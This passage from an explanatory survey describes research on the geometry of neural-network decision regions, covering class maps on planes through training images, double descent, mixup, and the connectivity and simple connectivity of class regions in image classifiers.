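These results are all correlations. Novak and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a large network can fit the same data in many ways, which makes a stable fit more likely, while a small network needs extreme weights to fit the data.

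### Convolutional networks and longer training

The study covered only fully connected networks, because it measured many networks and each measurement takes a lot of computation. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) notes this limit and proposes output sensitivity as an indicator of generalisation in a wider range of settings.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18, on CIFAR images. Their loops join eight shifted copies of one training image with straight lines, so they stay much closer to the data than the loops through three different images. They counted linear regions and measured how far each logit deviates from the chord between its values at the two ends of a line. The parabola example made the same comparison, but with the curve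 as the reference instead of the chord.

For both networks, the deviation from the chord was larger on at least 99 per cent of the loops when some of the training labels were wrong. Wrong labels had opposite effects on the number of regions, which fell on practically every loop in VGG8 and rose on most loops in ResNet18. Across all the training conditions, the deviation also predicted test error better than the number of regions did. In a series of increasingly wide ResNet18 networks trained with 20 per cent wrong labels, the deviation and test error both peaked at the width where the network could first fit every label. Beyond that width both fell, while the number of regions kept growing. So in convolutional networks too, transition counts are a weak guide to results on new images, and a steadier output is linked to better results.

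However, a steady output around a training image can be a bad sign. Gamba (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found that when small networks fit their data exactly, their output changes sharply around the training images, while large networks are smooth around each training image even if its label is wrong. A large network therefore predicts the wrong label over a wide area around a mislabelled image.

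Khromov and Singh (2023) ran the closest large-scale test of true blends in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They took the 1,000 ImageNet training images at which a ResNet18 had the highest Jacobian norm and made a million random blends of them. The norms at the blends were higher than those of the training set as a whole, but by less than a factor of two, even though the blends came from the most sensitive images. The sharp dips on MNIST suggest a much larger contrast. The two results are hard to compare directly because Khromov and Singh measured the largest effect of a small change rather than the average effect, and used weighted averages of images rather than an ellipse through them. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, they found that the output changed most steeply near the boundaries between classes, which fits the simpler explanation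 of the MNIST loops.

The number of units that switch near a training image also depends on how long training lasts. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, counted these units in a small neighbourhood of each image during training. In several kinds of network, including convolutional ones, the count fell, rose and then fell again long after the network had fitted its training images. In a small MNIST network, this last fall began after roughly 10,000 of 100,000 steps. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the same late smoothing around the training examples. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that fewer regions lie near the data when training penalises large weights more heavily.

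In contrast, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its region stays close to one divided by the number of units throughout training on MNIST. The nearest edge can stay in place while the others move away, and the networks may not have trained long enough for the late fall to appear. Humayun and colleagues saw the fall on CIFAR-10 in a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. They report that the delayed gains in accuracy do not occur with batch normalisation.

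Humayun and colleagues also mapped the regions of their MNIST network on a plane through three training images. Late in training, the edges between regions had become sparser around the images and denser along the line where the predicted class changes.

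## Maps of the predicted class on a plane through three training images

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) mapped the class that CIFAR-10 classifiers predict at each point on a plane through three training images. They wanted to know whether a network trained twice, from different random starting parameters, divides up the space between its examples in the same way, and how that division changes as networks get wider.

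### From three images to a map

Three images determine a plane in the space of all images, just as three points in a room do, unless they happen to lie on one line. Each point on the plane needs two coordinates. Let v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁. The first coordinate, a, measures steps along v₁. The second, b, measures steps along w, the part of v₂ at right angles to v₁:

w = v₂ − c·v₁, with c = (v₁·v₂)/(v₁·v₁)

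The image at the point (a, b) is then

x(a, b) = x₁ + a·v₁ + b·w

Suppose the images have only three pixels each: x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0) and x₃ = (0, 0, 1). Then v₁ = (−1, 1, 0), v₂ = (−1, 0, 1), c = 1/2 and w = (−1/2, −1/2, 1), which gives

x(a, b) = (1 − a − b/2, a − b/2, b)

| Coordinates (a, b) | Image | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | first image |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | second image |
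| (0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | third image |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | a blend of all three |
| (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 1) | outside the triangle |

The last image has a pixel darker than black, but a network can process it like any other list of numbers.

Somepalli and colleagues varied both coordinates from −0.1 to 1.1, extending the first axis where necessary to include the third image. They turned each grid point back into an image, fed that image to the network and coloured the point by the predicted class. The triangle of true blends fills at most about 35 per cent of this frame, so most points give at least one image a negative weight, as the MNIST loops did.

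The map shows little unless the plane passes through real images. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of three photographs and mapped the plane through the shuffled images, they found mostly large, smooth regions. They also proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough gives nearly the same output for almost every image made of random pixels.

### Training the same network twice

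To compare two networks, they fed both the same 2,500 points from each of 500 planes and calculated the share of points on which the predicted classes matched. The scores below compare networks of the same architecture trained from different random starts. ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks. ViT (a vision transformer) and MLPMixer cut the image into patches and differ in how they combine information across them. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of training data, and SAM modifies SGD to favour parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

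| Architecture | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| MLPMixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| ViT | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Two ResNet-18s that each classify 95.3 per cent of the test images correctly must agree on at least 90.6 per cent of them, since both are right on at least that many. On the planes, they agree on only 83.7 per cent of the points. Retraining this network therefore changes its predictions around and between training images more than its predictions for test images.

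The convolutional networks had very similar maps, with or without skip connections. The maps of MLPMixer, ViT and a fully connected network differed substantially from the convolutional ones and from each other. On one plane, ViT and MLPMixer consistently produced an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. The fully connected network divided the plane into many more regions.

Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test images but draw very different boundaries. Their accuracy figures contradict the claim about similar predictions. ResNet-18 was right on 95.3 per cent of the images and ViT on 75.5 per cent, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8 per cent. Their ViT was small, with six layers, and a more accurate one might have had maps closer to ResNet-18's. But accuracy cannot explain all the differences, because with SGD,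 MLPMixer was more accurate than ViT but less consistent from one run to the next.

Wider convolutional networks, which have more channels per layer, had more consistent maps. The widest network in the study, a WideResNet with 30 times the basic number of channels, had the most consistent maps. Training one network to imitate another's outputs made their maps more similar in almost every pairing.

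### Fragmentation near the point of exact fit

Consistency generally rises with width, except at some intermediate sizes. As networks of one type get wider, their error on new images can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit its training data.

A straight line shows why a model that can only just fit its training data is fragile. A line has two adjustable numbers, just enough to fit two points. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, and the training points are at x = 0 and x = 0.1, but the second is wrongly labelled 0.1. The line through both points is y = x, which is wrong by 1 at x = 1, ten times the error in the label. A more flexible curve can pass through both points and stay close to 0 elsewhere, but training has to select such a curve. *From Approximation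 to Emergence* (2026) explains the peak in the same way, and adds that double descent does not mean larger models always do better.

To see what happens on the planes, Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of many widths, up to the standard 64, for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. They trained one series with correct labels and another with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. Test error showed a pronounced second peak only in the series with wrong labels, where it reached a low at width 4, peaked at width 10 and fell at larger widths.

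They then counted the separate single-class regions on each plane and averaged the count over 1,000 planes. With wrong labels, the count peaked sharply near width 10 and fell in wider networks. With correct labels, the peak was smaller and came around width 7. In one example, the plane ran through three correctly labelled images, but other images in the training set had wrong labels. The width-4 network got only one of the three right, with low confidence. The width-10 network got all three right, but its map was broken into small, irregular regions. By width 20, the boundaries were much smoother.

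The fragments also changed from run to run. Agreement between two networks was high at small and large widths but fell sharply near width 10, whether the runs differed in their starting parameters or in their random sample of data. This matches the theory of simpler models, in which predictions near the threshold depend heavily on chance. But in those models the peak comes exactly where training error reaches zero, while at width 10 these networks had still not fitted some of the mislabelled images.

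### The effect of wrong labels

Wrong labels could raise the test error in two ways. A network that fits a mislabelled image must put a region of the wrong class around it, and test images could fall into that region. Fitting mislabelled images could also make the boundaries unstable everywhere. Somepalli and colleagues favour the second explanation. The widest networks fit almost all the mislabelled images with far fewer regions than the width-10 network, so most of that network's regions were not needed to fit them. They also measured how far one can move from an image in a random direction before the predicted class changes. As the width increased beyond 10, this distance grew even for mislabelled images, so the regions around those images expanded while the test error fell.

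*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, by Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, measures how steeply the loss changes at each training image and along short chains of slightly altered copies of it, rather than mapping classes on a plane. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels, the steepness and curvature of the loss peaked at width 15, the smallest that fitted every label, and fell rapidly in wider networks. The peak was higher around mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer images of each, the peak appeared without any added label errors.

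In another experiment, they gave wrong labels to 80 per cent of the training images in 20 of the 100 classes. As networks grew, test error still fell a second time in the other classes, but not in the 20 corrupted ones. Instability can therefore explain the peak in average error, but large networks still make mistakes near the images whose wrong labels they have learned.

Errors that vary between runs tend to cancel when several networks are averaged, so averaging should remove the peak if such errors cause it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels. The rise in test error between widths 8 and 10 disappeared when they averaged the probabilities of 32 or more networks. With completely random labels, a rise in loss remained after averaging 16 ordinary networks. Averaging eight networks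 trained with added random noise kept the loss at about 2.30, compared with 8.66 for single ordinary networks. A network that gives each of the ten classes equal probability also has a loss of about 2.30.

These results fit the instability account, but that account is still incomplete. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can describe double descent rigorously in linear regression and a few similar models but still lack a full theory for deep networks.

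### Computing the boundaries exactly

Sampling on a grid can make a plane look more or less fragmented than it is. If the 2,500 points form a 50 by 50 square, neighbouring points along the first axis are about 2.4 per cent of its unit length apart. A narrower strip of another class can lie undetected between them, and two regions joined by a narrow bridge can look separate. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), which builds whole surfaces inside one class, also notes that matching labels at sampled points do not prove that the points between them have the same label.

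*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the class boundaries on a plane without sampling, for networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. It starts with a polygon on the plane and cuts it along the straight lines where first-layer units switch on or off. Within each piece, the first layer is a single affine function, so each second-layer unit also switches along a straight line, which usually changes direction in the next piece. The method cuts each piece along these lines and repeats this for each later layer. In the final pieces all the logits are affine, so the boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal, consists of straight segments.

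For example, a network might have two first-layer units, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), and predict class 1 when their sum is greater than 1. The lines a = 0 and b = 0 cut the plane into four pieces. Where a and b are both positive, the class boundary is the line a + b = 1. Where only a is positive, it is a = 1, and where only b is positive, it is b = 1. Where both are negative, the sum is 0, so there is no boundary. The segments join into one line with bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A grid of sampled points would show this shape only approximately.

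The method is exact but slow, and took about seven minutes to find 1,000 linear regions in a VGG16 with 138 million parameters. It also yields images that lie precisely on a class boundary. In an MNIST network, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s to a person, which suggests that part of the boundary was in the wrong place.

### Training on blends

The method that *mixup* introduced trains a network on blends x(α) of two images and gives each blend a target y(α) that mixes their labels with the same weight:

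y(α) = αy₁ + (1−α)y₂

Here y₁ and y₂ list the target probability of each class. If x₁ shows a cat, x₂ shows a dog and α is 0.7, the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. At each training step, α is drawn at random from a Beta distribution. A single setting of that distribution determines whether most blends are close to one of the two images or nearer half and half.

On blends of two CIFAR-10 training images, the network trained in this way was less likely than an ordinary network to predict a class that neither image belonged to, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input. Test error also fell, from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent for one ResNet-18. When half the training labels were wrong, the final test error fell much further, from 44.6 to 12.7 per cent, and the network fitted only a minority of the wrong labels.

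Training with mixup barely changes the maps of predicted class. Somepalli and colleagues found 77 per cent agreement between ResNet-18s trained with and without it, a little below their scores for ordinary retraining, and describe the regions as almost the same. This may be because a map shows the same class at a point whether the network's probability for that class is 0.51 or 0.99, and mixup mainly changes the probabilities.

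Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, compared a network's class probabilities for a blend of two images, p(x(α)), with the same blend of its probabilities for each image, αp(x₁) + (1−α)p(x₂). They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a network is certain that one image shows a cat and the other a dog. Halfway between them, the blended probabilities are 0.5 for each class. If the network instead gives the blended image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

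Medina and colleagues trained a "student" network on blends of examples, using both the blended labels and the outputs of a "teacher" network trained in the usual way. The student's output followed the straight line between examples more closely than the teacher's did, so it cannot have learned this only by copying the teacher. On CIFAR and ImageNet, students were also about ten times less overconfident than the baseline.

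### When a blend looks like something else

Mixup's straight-line target for a blended image is sometimes wrong. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show a blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 that looks like an 8. Its mixup target is half 1 and half 5, although very similar images in the training set are labelled 8. They call this manifold intrusion. If the blend and a real 8 were identical and equally frequent, the network would minimise its average loss by giving a probability of 0.5 to 8 and 0.25 each to 1 and 5, so it could not fit either target. They add a second network that learns which blending weights are safe for each group of images.

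Such conflicts do not always occur. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that mixup fits the original examples under fairly mild conditions, although it also constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to fit them.

Blending inside the network might avoid some of the collisions. In *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018), each training step picks a layer at random and computes that layer's representations of two batches of images. It blends the representations and the labels with the same weight, passes the blended representations through the remaining layers and adjusts all the parameters, including those before the blended layer. The earlier layers can therefore learn to arrange the representations so that blends do not coincide with those of other examples.

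In a two-dimensional test problem, training on blended representations produced a smoother class boundary and a wide band of low confidence between the classes. The representations of each class also varied in fewer directions. On CIFAR-10, one network's test error fell from 4.83 per cent without blending to 3.82 per cent with blended images and 2.95 per cent with blended representations.

Manifold intrusion can still happen, because nothing guarantees that the learned representation is well arranged. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) makes this point and describes variants that blend only neighbouring examples. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in text. They blended the representations of two sentences and had a language model turn the result into a new sentence. The new sentence often belonged entirely to one of the two original classes, or to neither,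 so the blended label did not fit. Some of these mismatches could come from the language model's reconstruction rather than the blend. Relabelling each new sentence reduced the problem.

### What a flat slice leaves out

A plane shows two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. A step in a random direction typically has about 2.6 per cent of its length in any given plane, and the map does not show the rest of the step.

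This matters most for judging how close an image is to a class boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the direction in which the boundary was nearest to each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, then the next nearest at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. In an ordinarily trained network, even the change needed to cross the boundary in the fiftieth direction was not visually noticeable. Between these directions the boundary was usually only slightly farther away. An image can therefore be in the middle of a large single-colour region on a map even though a change too small to see, in any of dozens of directions off the plane, would alter its predicted class. The random-direction distances that Somepalli and colleagues measured also miss these nearby boundaries.

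Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curved more near these closest crossings than between two test images. A plane through three photographs mostly crosses the boundary between photographs, so it may make the boundary look simpler than it is near the closest crossings. Adversarially trained networks had boundaries that were flatter in both places and farther from the images.

A slice can be adequate for other purposes, such as measuring the size and number of linear regions. These varied little when Humayun and colleagues turned their plane to random orientations around the same image. Averages of this kind depend much less on the choice of plane than the distance to the nearest boundary does.

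The number of separate class regions is harder to interpret, because two patches of "frog" on a map can belong to a single region that joins up outside the plane, just as a flat cut through a ring doughnut can produce two separate discs. Fragmentation on a plane is good evidence that the boundary is irregular there, but finding out whether two images of the same class lie in one connected region requires searching for a path between them that can leave the plane.

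## Paths and surfaces that stay inside one class

A decision region is connected if every pair of images in it can be joined by a continuous path that stays inside it. If a classifier's "frog" region is connected, any image in it can change gradually into any other while the network keeps classifying it as a frog. Otherwise, the region consists of separate pieces.

### Bending the straight line

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, devised a simple search for such a path. It starts from two images x₁ and x₂ with the same predicted label:

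1. Take the midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. If the network gives the midpoint another label, add the smallest change that restores the label.
3. Check points along the two straight segments that join the midpoint to x₁ and x₂.
4. If any of these points has another label, repeat the procedure on each half.

They applied the search to CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the second, the second image was a photograph of something else, altered so that the network gave it the first image's label. In the third, the second image was random noise altered in the same way. The search found a path for every pair.

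The paths were almost straight. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), a fuller version of the work, reports that a path had about ten intermediate points on average but was only about 0.01 per cent longer than the straight line. A path with a single bend in the middle would be that much longer if the bend lay off the line by 0.7 per cent of the distance between the two images.

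The bends are small, but they matter because the regions are not convex, meaning that some weighted averages of their points fall outside them. About 80 per cent of random blends of two images from the same class kept the label, but blends of five or more usually lost it.

In 2017 Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a path always exists. In 2018 they wrote more cautiously that the evidence hints at this, because their check could miss a boundary between two neighbouring points. They spaced those points at one ten-thousandth of the distance between the endpoint images. The experiment is strong evidence against large islands. If every class had an island with 1 per cent of its photographs, about 2 per cent of random pairs would have no path, which is about 20 of the 1,000 pairs tested. The experiment could easily miss small islands that contain no photographs.

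### Joining ships through other ships

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, used only straight lines. Their fully connected network distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10 with 84 per cent accuracy on test images. It took 200 wavelet coefficients as input instead of pixels. These coefficients summarise an image's light and dark patterns at several scales.

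Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew a straight line between each pair of correctly classified ship images in the test set, and 89 per cent of the lines stayed in the "ship" region. Every image had such a direct link to at least 220 others. Where a direct line left the region, a chain of lines through other ship images joined the pair within it. The chains establish only that all these images belong to one connected region. They don't establish that the region is star-shaped, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call it, because that would require a central point with a direct line to every other point in the region.

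Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, obtained a similar result for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They tested 25 pairs of images from the same class. For 19 pairs, a straight line between the images stayed inside the class. The other six needed a curved path, which they found by lowering the loss along the path rather than by correcting labels. In the network's last-layer representation, straight lines stayed inside the class for all 25 pairs. They must do so because the map from that layer to the logits is affine, which makes each class region convex.

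### A path can cross pictures of something else

*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proves that in some networks the inputs assigned to each class form a single connected region. In these networks, no hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, starting from the input. The units must also be of a suitable kind, such as leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, and the weights must meet a condition that nearly all weights satisfy. Each class's region is convex, and therefore connected, in the last hidden layer. Under these conditions, the inputs that lead to a connected region of one layer also form a connected region in the layer before, so the images assigned to the class form a connected region too.

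The theorem does not explain the experiments on convolutional networks. A first layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image into 65,536, which violates the width condition. The theorem also does not hold for ordinary ReLUs. Nguyen and colleagues give a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each that has a region in two pieces.

They also argue that forced connectedness can do harm. They rotated an image of a handwritten 1 to make two classes, one of nearly upright digits and one of digits tilted 15 to 20 degrees to either side. The natural region for tilted digits has two separate parts, but their network was too narrow to produce a disconnected region. They traced a path from a left-tilted digit to a right-tilted one. The network labelled every image along it "tilted", although the images in the middle looked upright.

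Large networks trained on photographs have paths of this kind too. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved a source image towards a target image of another class in small steps. At each step they removed the part of the movement that would have changed the network's confidence in the source class, and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. One path began at an image of a goose and ended at an image that a person would call a Scottish terrier, but a ResNet-50 classified the images as "goose" with high confidence throughout.

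Even the straight line from a source image to the end of its path usually stayed in the class. In tests with about 1,000 source images and five targets for each, the ResNet-50's confidence averaged 0.96 along these lines, but only 0.56 over the flat triangle between a source image and two such end points. A flat surface can therefore leave the class even when two of its sides stay inside, but a bent surface might be able to remain in it.

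### Why a path does not rule out a hole

A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Equivalently, every loop can be filled with a surface that lies in the region. A flat ring is connected, because a path inside it joins any two of its points, but it is not simply connected, because no surface inside the ring can fill a loop around the hole.

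Extra dimensions remove some obstacles of this kind. A loop of string around a ball hanging in the middle of a room can slide off over the top, but a loop around a pole that runs from floor to ceiling cannot come free.

Image space can contain obstacles like the pole. Suppose a classifier answers "frog" for every CIFAR image except those in which two particular pixel values are both close to mid-grey. A loop of "frog" images can circle the excluded region if the first value becomes bright, then the second becomes bright, then the first becomes dark, then the second becomes dark. Every surface that fills this loop contains an excluded image, because both values must be mid-grey somewhere on it, whatever the other 3,070 values are. The search by Fawzi and colleagues would still find a path between any two "frog" images here, because the path only has to go around the excluded images.

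Holes also affect whether one path can be gradually deformed into another. If four images lie on a loop, two routes lead from the first to the third, one through the second and one through the fourth. If a surface inside the class fills the loop, one route can be deformed into the other without the label changing.

### Filling a loop with small patches

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, published in May 2026, Swaminathan and Akgün tried to fill such loops in trained networks. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, using paths along which the label stayed the same. A program then built a surface across the loop while keeping the loop itself fixed.

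The program begins with one four-sided patch that spans the whole loop. If the sampled points on the patch have the right label, the patch is finished. Otherwise the program splits it into four. Each new interior corner, or vertex, starts as an average of neighbouring vertices. If the network gives it another label, the program shifts it slightly until the network gives it the right one. The program then repeats the procedure on each smaller patch.

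A patch is also finished once it is small enough. For two images u and v with D pixel values between 0 and 255, the distance is the root-mean-square difference

√((1/D) · Σ_i (u_i − v_i)²)

and the program accepts a patch when the greatest distance across it is at most 0.5, or half a grey level. If a patch is still too large when the program reaches its limit on splitting, the loop remains unresolved.

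A difference of half a grey level is imperceptible when it is spread evenly over the image. But the measure is an average, and an ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so two images can also be half a grey level apart if they differ by 194 levels in a single value and agree in all the others.

### A region with a known hole

A program that filled every loop, holes or no holes, would prove nothing. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore built an artificial classifier whose region is a ring in two coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070, much like the mid-grey example. A loop that did not go around the hole needed only one patch. Loops that did go around it gave these results:

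| Radius of the hole, in grey levels | Unresolved patches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14,732 | not filled |
| 4 | 1,456 | not filled |
| 1 | 96 | not filled |
| 0.5 | 24 | not filled |
| 0.25 | 0 | filled, hole missed |

The program also missed two smaller holes, and geometry explains the pattern. Repair moves each vertex inside the hole to the hole's edge, so somewhere on the surface neighbouring vertices end up on opposite sides of the hole. The patch between them cannot shrink much below the width of the hole, however often the program splits it. A hole of radius 0.25 is half a grey level wide, exactly the size at which the program accepts a patch without further checks. The limit could differ for holes of other shapes, and Swaminathan and Akgün do not treat it as a general minimum.

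### Six thousand loops in ImageNet networks

Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop per class, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in each of six networks. Four were convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and two were transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The program filled all 6,000 loops.

Depending on the network, between 6.5 and 41.5 per cent of the loops needed no splitting. The median number of patches was about 360 for Swin-T and more than 15,000 for DenseNet-121. Connecting the same four images in a different order produced 800 more loops, and the program filled all of them, but in about one class in five, whether the first patch needed splitting depended on the order. The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a class region is.

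For each class, Swaminathan and Akgün used the first four images that the network assigned to it and that kept their label after being saved and reloaded, rather than a random sample. In 37 cases they replaced images because a chosen one failed this check. The check excludes some images very close to a boundary, and a random choice might have produced harder loops.

Near the middle of a filled surface, the images are roughly blends of all four photographs and do not look natural. The repairs are tiny. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined closely, no repair moved a vertex by more than about 0.05 grey levels from its starting average. The surfaces are therefore evidence about the labels a network assigns, but they would be of little use for morphing one frog into another.

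### Trained and untrained networks

To see whether training matters, Swaminathan and Akgün compared two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 with two that still had their random starting parameters. One untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, which left nothing to compare. So they subtracted each class's average logit over the test images from its logit for each image, and used the class with the highest adjusted logit as the prediction.

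| | Trained | Random, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Loops tested | 2,000 | 1,520 |
| Loops filled | 2,000 | 877 |
| Share of the initial surface with the right label | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The adjusted random networks also needed a median of about 7.5 times as many patches and 9.7 times as many repairs, so their regions were much more fragmented on the scale of these surfaces. The 643 unfilled loops do not necessarily surround holes, because a program with more time or a better repair step might fill some of them.

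The comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Subtracting the averages creates decision regions that neither random network had originally, and afterwards only about three-quarters of the classes had enough suitable images to form loops. The difficulty did not fall steadily during training. In one network, the median number of patches was about 25,900 after one pass through the data, 6,500 after three, 15,100 after ten and 16,000 after thirty.

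### How much the sampling can miss

Swaminathan and Akgün checked the labels between the sampled points by testing two Swin-T surfaces on a finer grid, where 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label. The other six were all in patches that had passed because of their size. The edges of large and small patches may also not match exactly where they meet, but the largest gap they found in three surfaces was about a millionth of the size threshold.

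They also varied the threshold. For 112 loops that the program filled at every setting, these were the average numbers of patches:

| Threshold, in grey levels | Average patches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 820 |
| 0.5 | 2,636 |
| 0.25 | 8,899 |
| 0.125 | 29,514 |

Each halving of the threshold more than tripled the number of patches. A patch whose sampled points all had the right label would not need another split, so this growth suggests that most patches passed because they were small, and that the program kept finding and repairing points with other labels at smaller scales. A few attempts also failed at the other thresholds, including 3 of 121 at the finest one.

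These results make it unlikely that the tested loops surround large holes, but the loops could still surround many small ones. The results are weaker evidence about a whole class region, which contains infinitely many loops that pass through no photograph.

### Connected, but close to a boundary everywhere

Adversarial examples show that most images lie very close to a boundary, which may seem hard to square with large connected regions. A cube shows that the two are compatible. It is connected, has no holes and is even convex. But in 3,072 dimensions, the share of a cube with sides of length 1 that lies more than 0.001 from every face is

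0.998³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.002

so 99.8 per cent of its points are within 0.001 of the surface.

A region can also be close to every other class at once. If ten thin coloured stripes are wound together into a spiral, each stripe is a single piece without holes, but a short step across the stripes leads from any colour to any other.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured something similar in CIFAR-10 networks. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9, and repeated this many times. Then they estimated in how many directions the resulting images varied, using

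d = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

where the λ_j are the variances of the images along perpendicular directions. If three variances are equal and the rest are zero, d is 3. For an ordinary network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas for real photographs of one class it was about 10.

Salvatore and colleagues' result is better understood as showing that the confident region of each class extends in nearly every direction in image space. They describe the region as filling nearly all of that space, which cannot be literally true of all ten classes, because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two of them. A high d also partly reflects how little the starting noise had to change to reach the class, because the noise already varies in every direction.

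This closeness helps explain why paths and surfaces are easy to build. Restoring a blended image's label takes a small change aimed at a particular class, the same kind of change that produces a targeted adversarial example. If every class has a region near every blend, the repairs are small and the path stays almost straight.

Across 18 networks, the ones more robust to adversarial examples had confident regions that varied in fewer directions and lay farther from random noise. For the most robust networks, d was about 250. Repairs should therefore need larger changes in adversarially trained networks, and paths between two images of the same class may have to bend more.

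## The rise in loss between two confidently classified images

A classifier can give the same label along a whole path and still assign that label a low probability in places. With 1,000 classes, the most probable class can have a probability just above 0.001. The cross-entropy loss is a stricter test, because it stays near zero only while the probability of the class stays near 1. A loss of 0.0001 corresponds to a probability of 0.9999, a loss of 0.001 to 0.999, and a loss of 0.69 to 0.5.

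Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far the loss rises between two images of one class and looked for paths that avoid the rise. They borrowed the idea from research on mode connectivity. In 2018, two groups found paths through parameter space that connect separately trained networks and keep the loss on the data low. Vrabel and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and changed the image. The 2024 preprint has the same main numbers, and the 2025 conference version adds more kinds of network.

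### Going around the highest point

The main experiments use GoogLeNet and ImageNet validation images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two images of the same class, A and C, each with a loss of about 10⁻⁴ or less. One pair shows jackfruit.
2. Calculate the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced blends of A and C, and call the blend with the highest loss B.
3. Adjust the pixels of B until its loss is low, and call the result B′.
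4. Join A to B′ and B′ to C with straight lines, and calculate the loss at 500 points along this new path.

In step 3, the optimiser minimises

−log p(x) + 0.1·(1/d)·Σ_i (x_i − b_i)² + λ·Σ |x_i − x_j|

where p(x) is the probability of the class, d is the number of pixel values and b_i are the pixel values of B. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second keeps the image close to B. The last sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels and discourages fine, noisy texture. Its weight λ varied between 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, depending on the class. The optimiser, Adam, took 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 0.005.

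The optimiser may move B only at right angles to the line from A to C, within the orthogonal hyperplane. In two dimensions, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (2, 0), it could move B up or down but not left or right. Without this restriction, it could lower the loss by sliding B towards A or C.

The loss stayed low along the whole path through B′. Vrabel and colleagues ignore any remaining rise below 0.001 and, if the rise is larger, apply the same procedure to each half of the path. In further examples from GoogLeNet, the highest loss on the new path was at most a tenth of the highest loss on the straight line.

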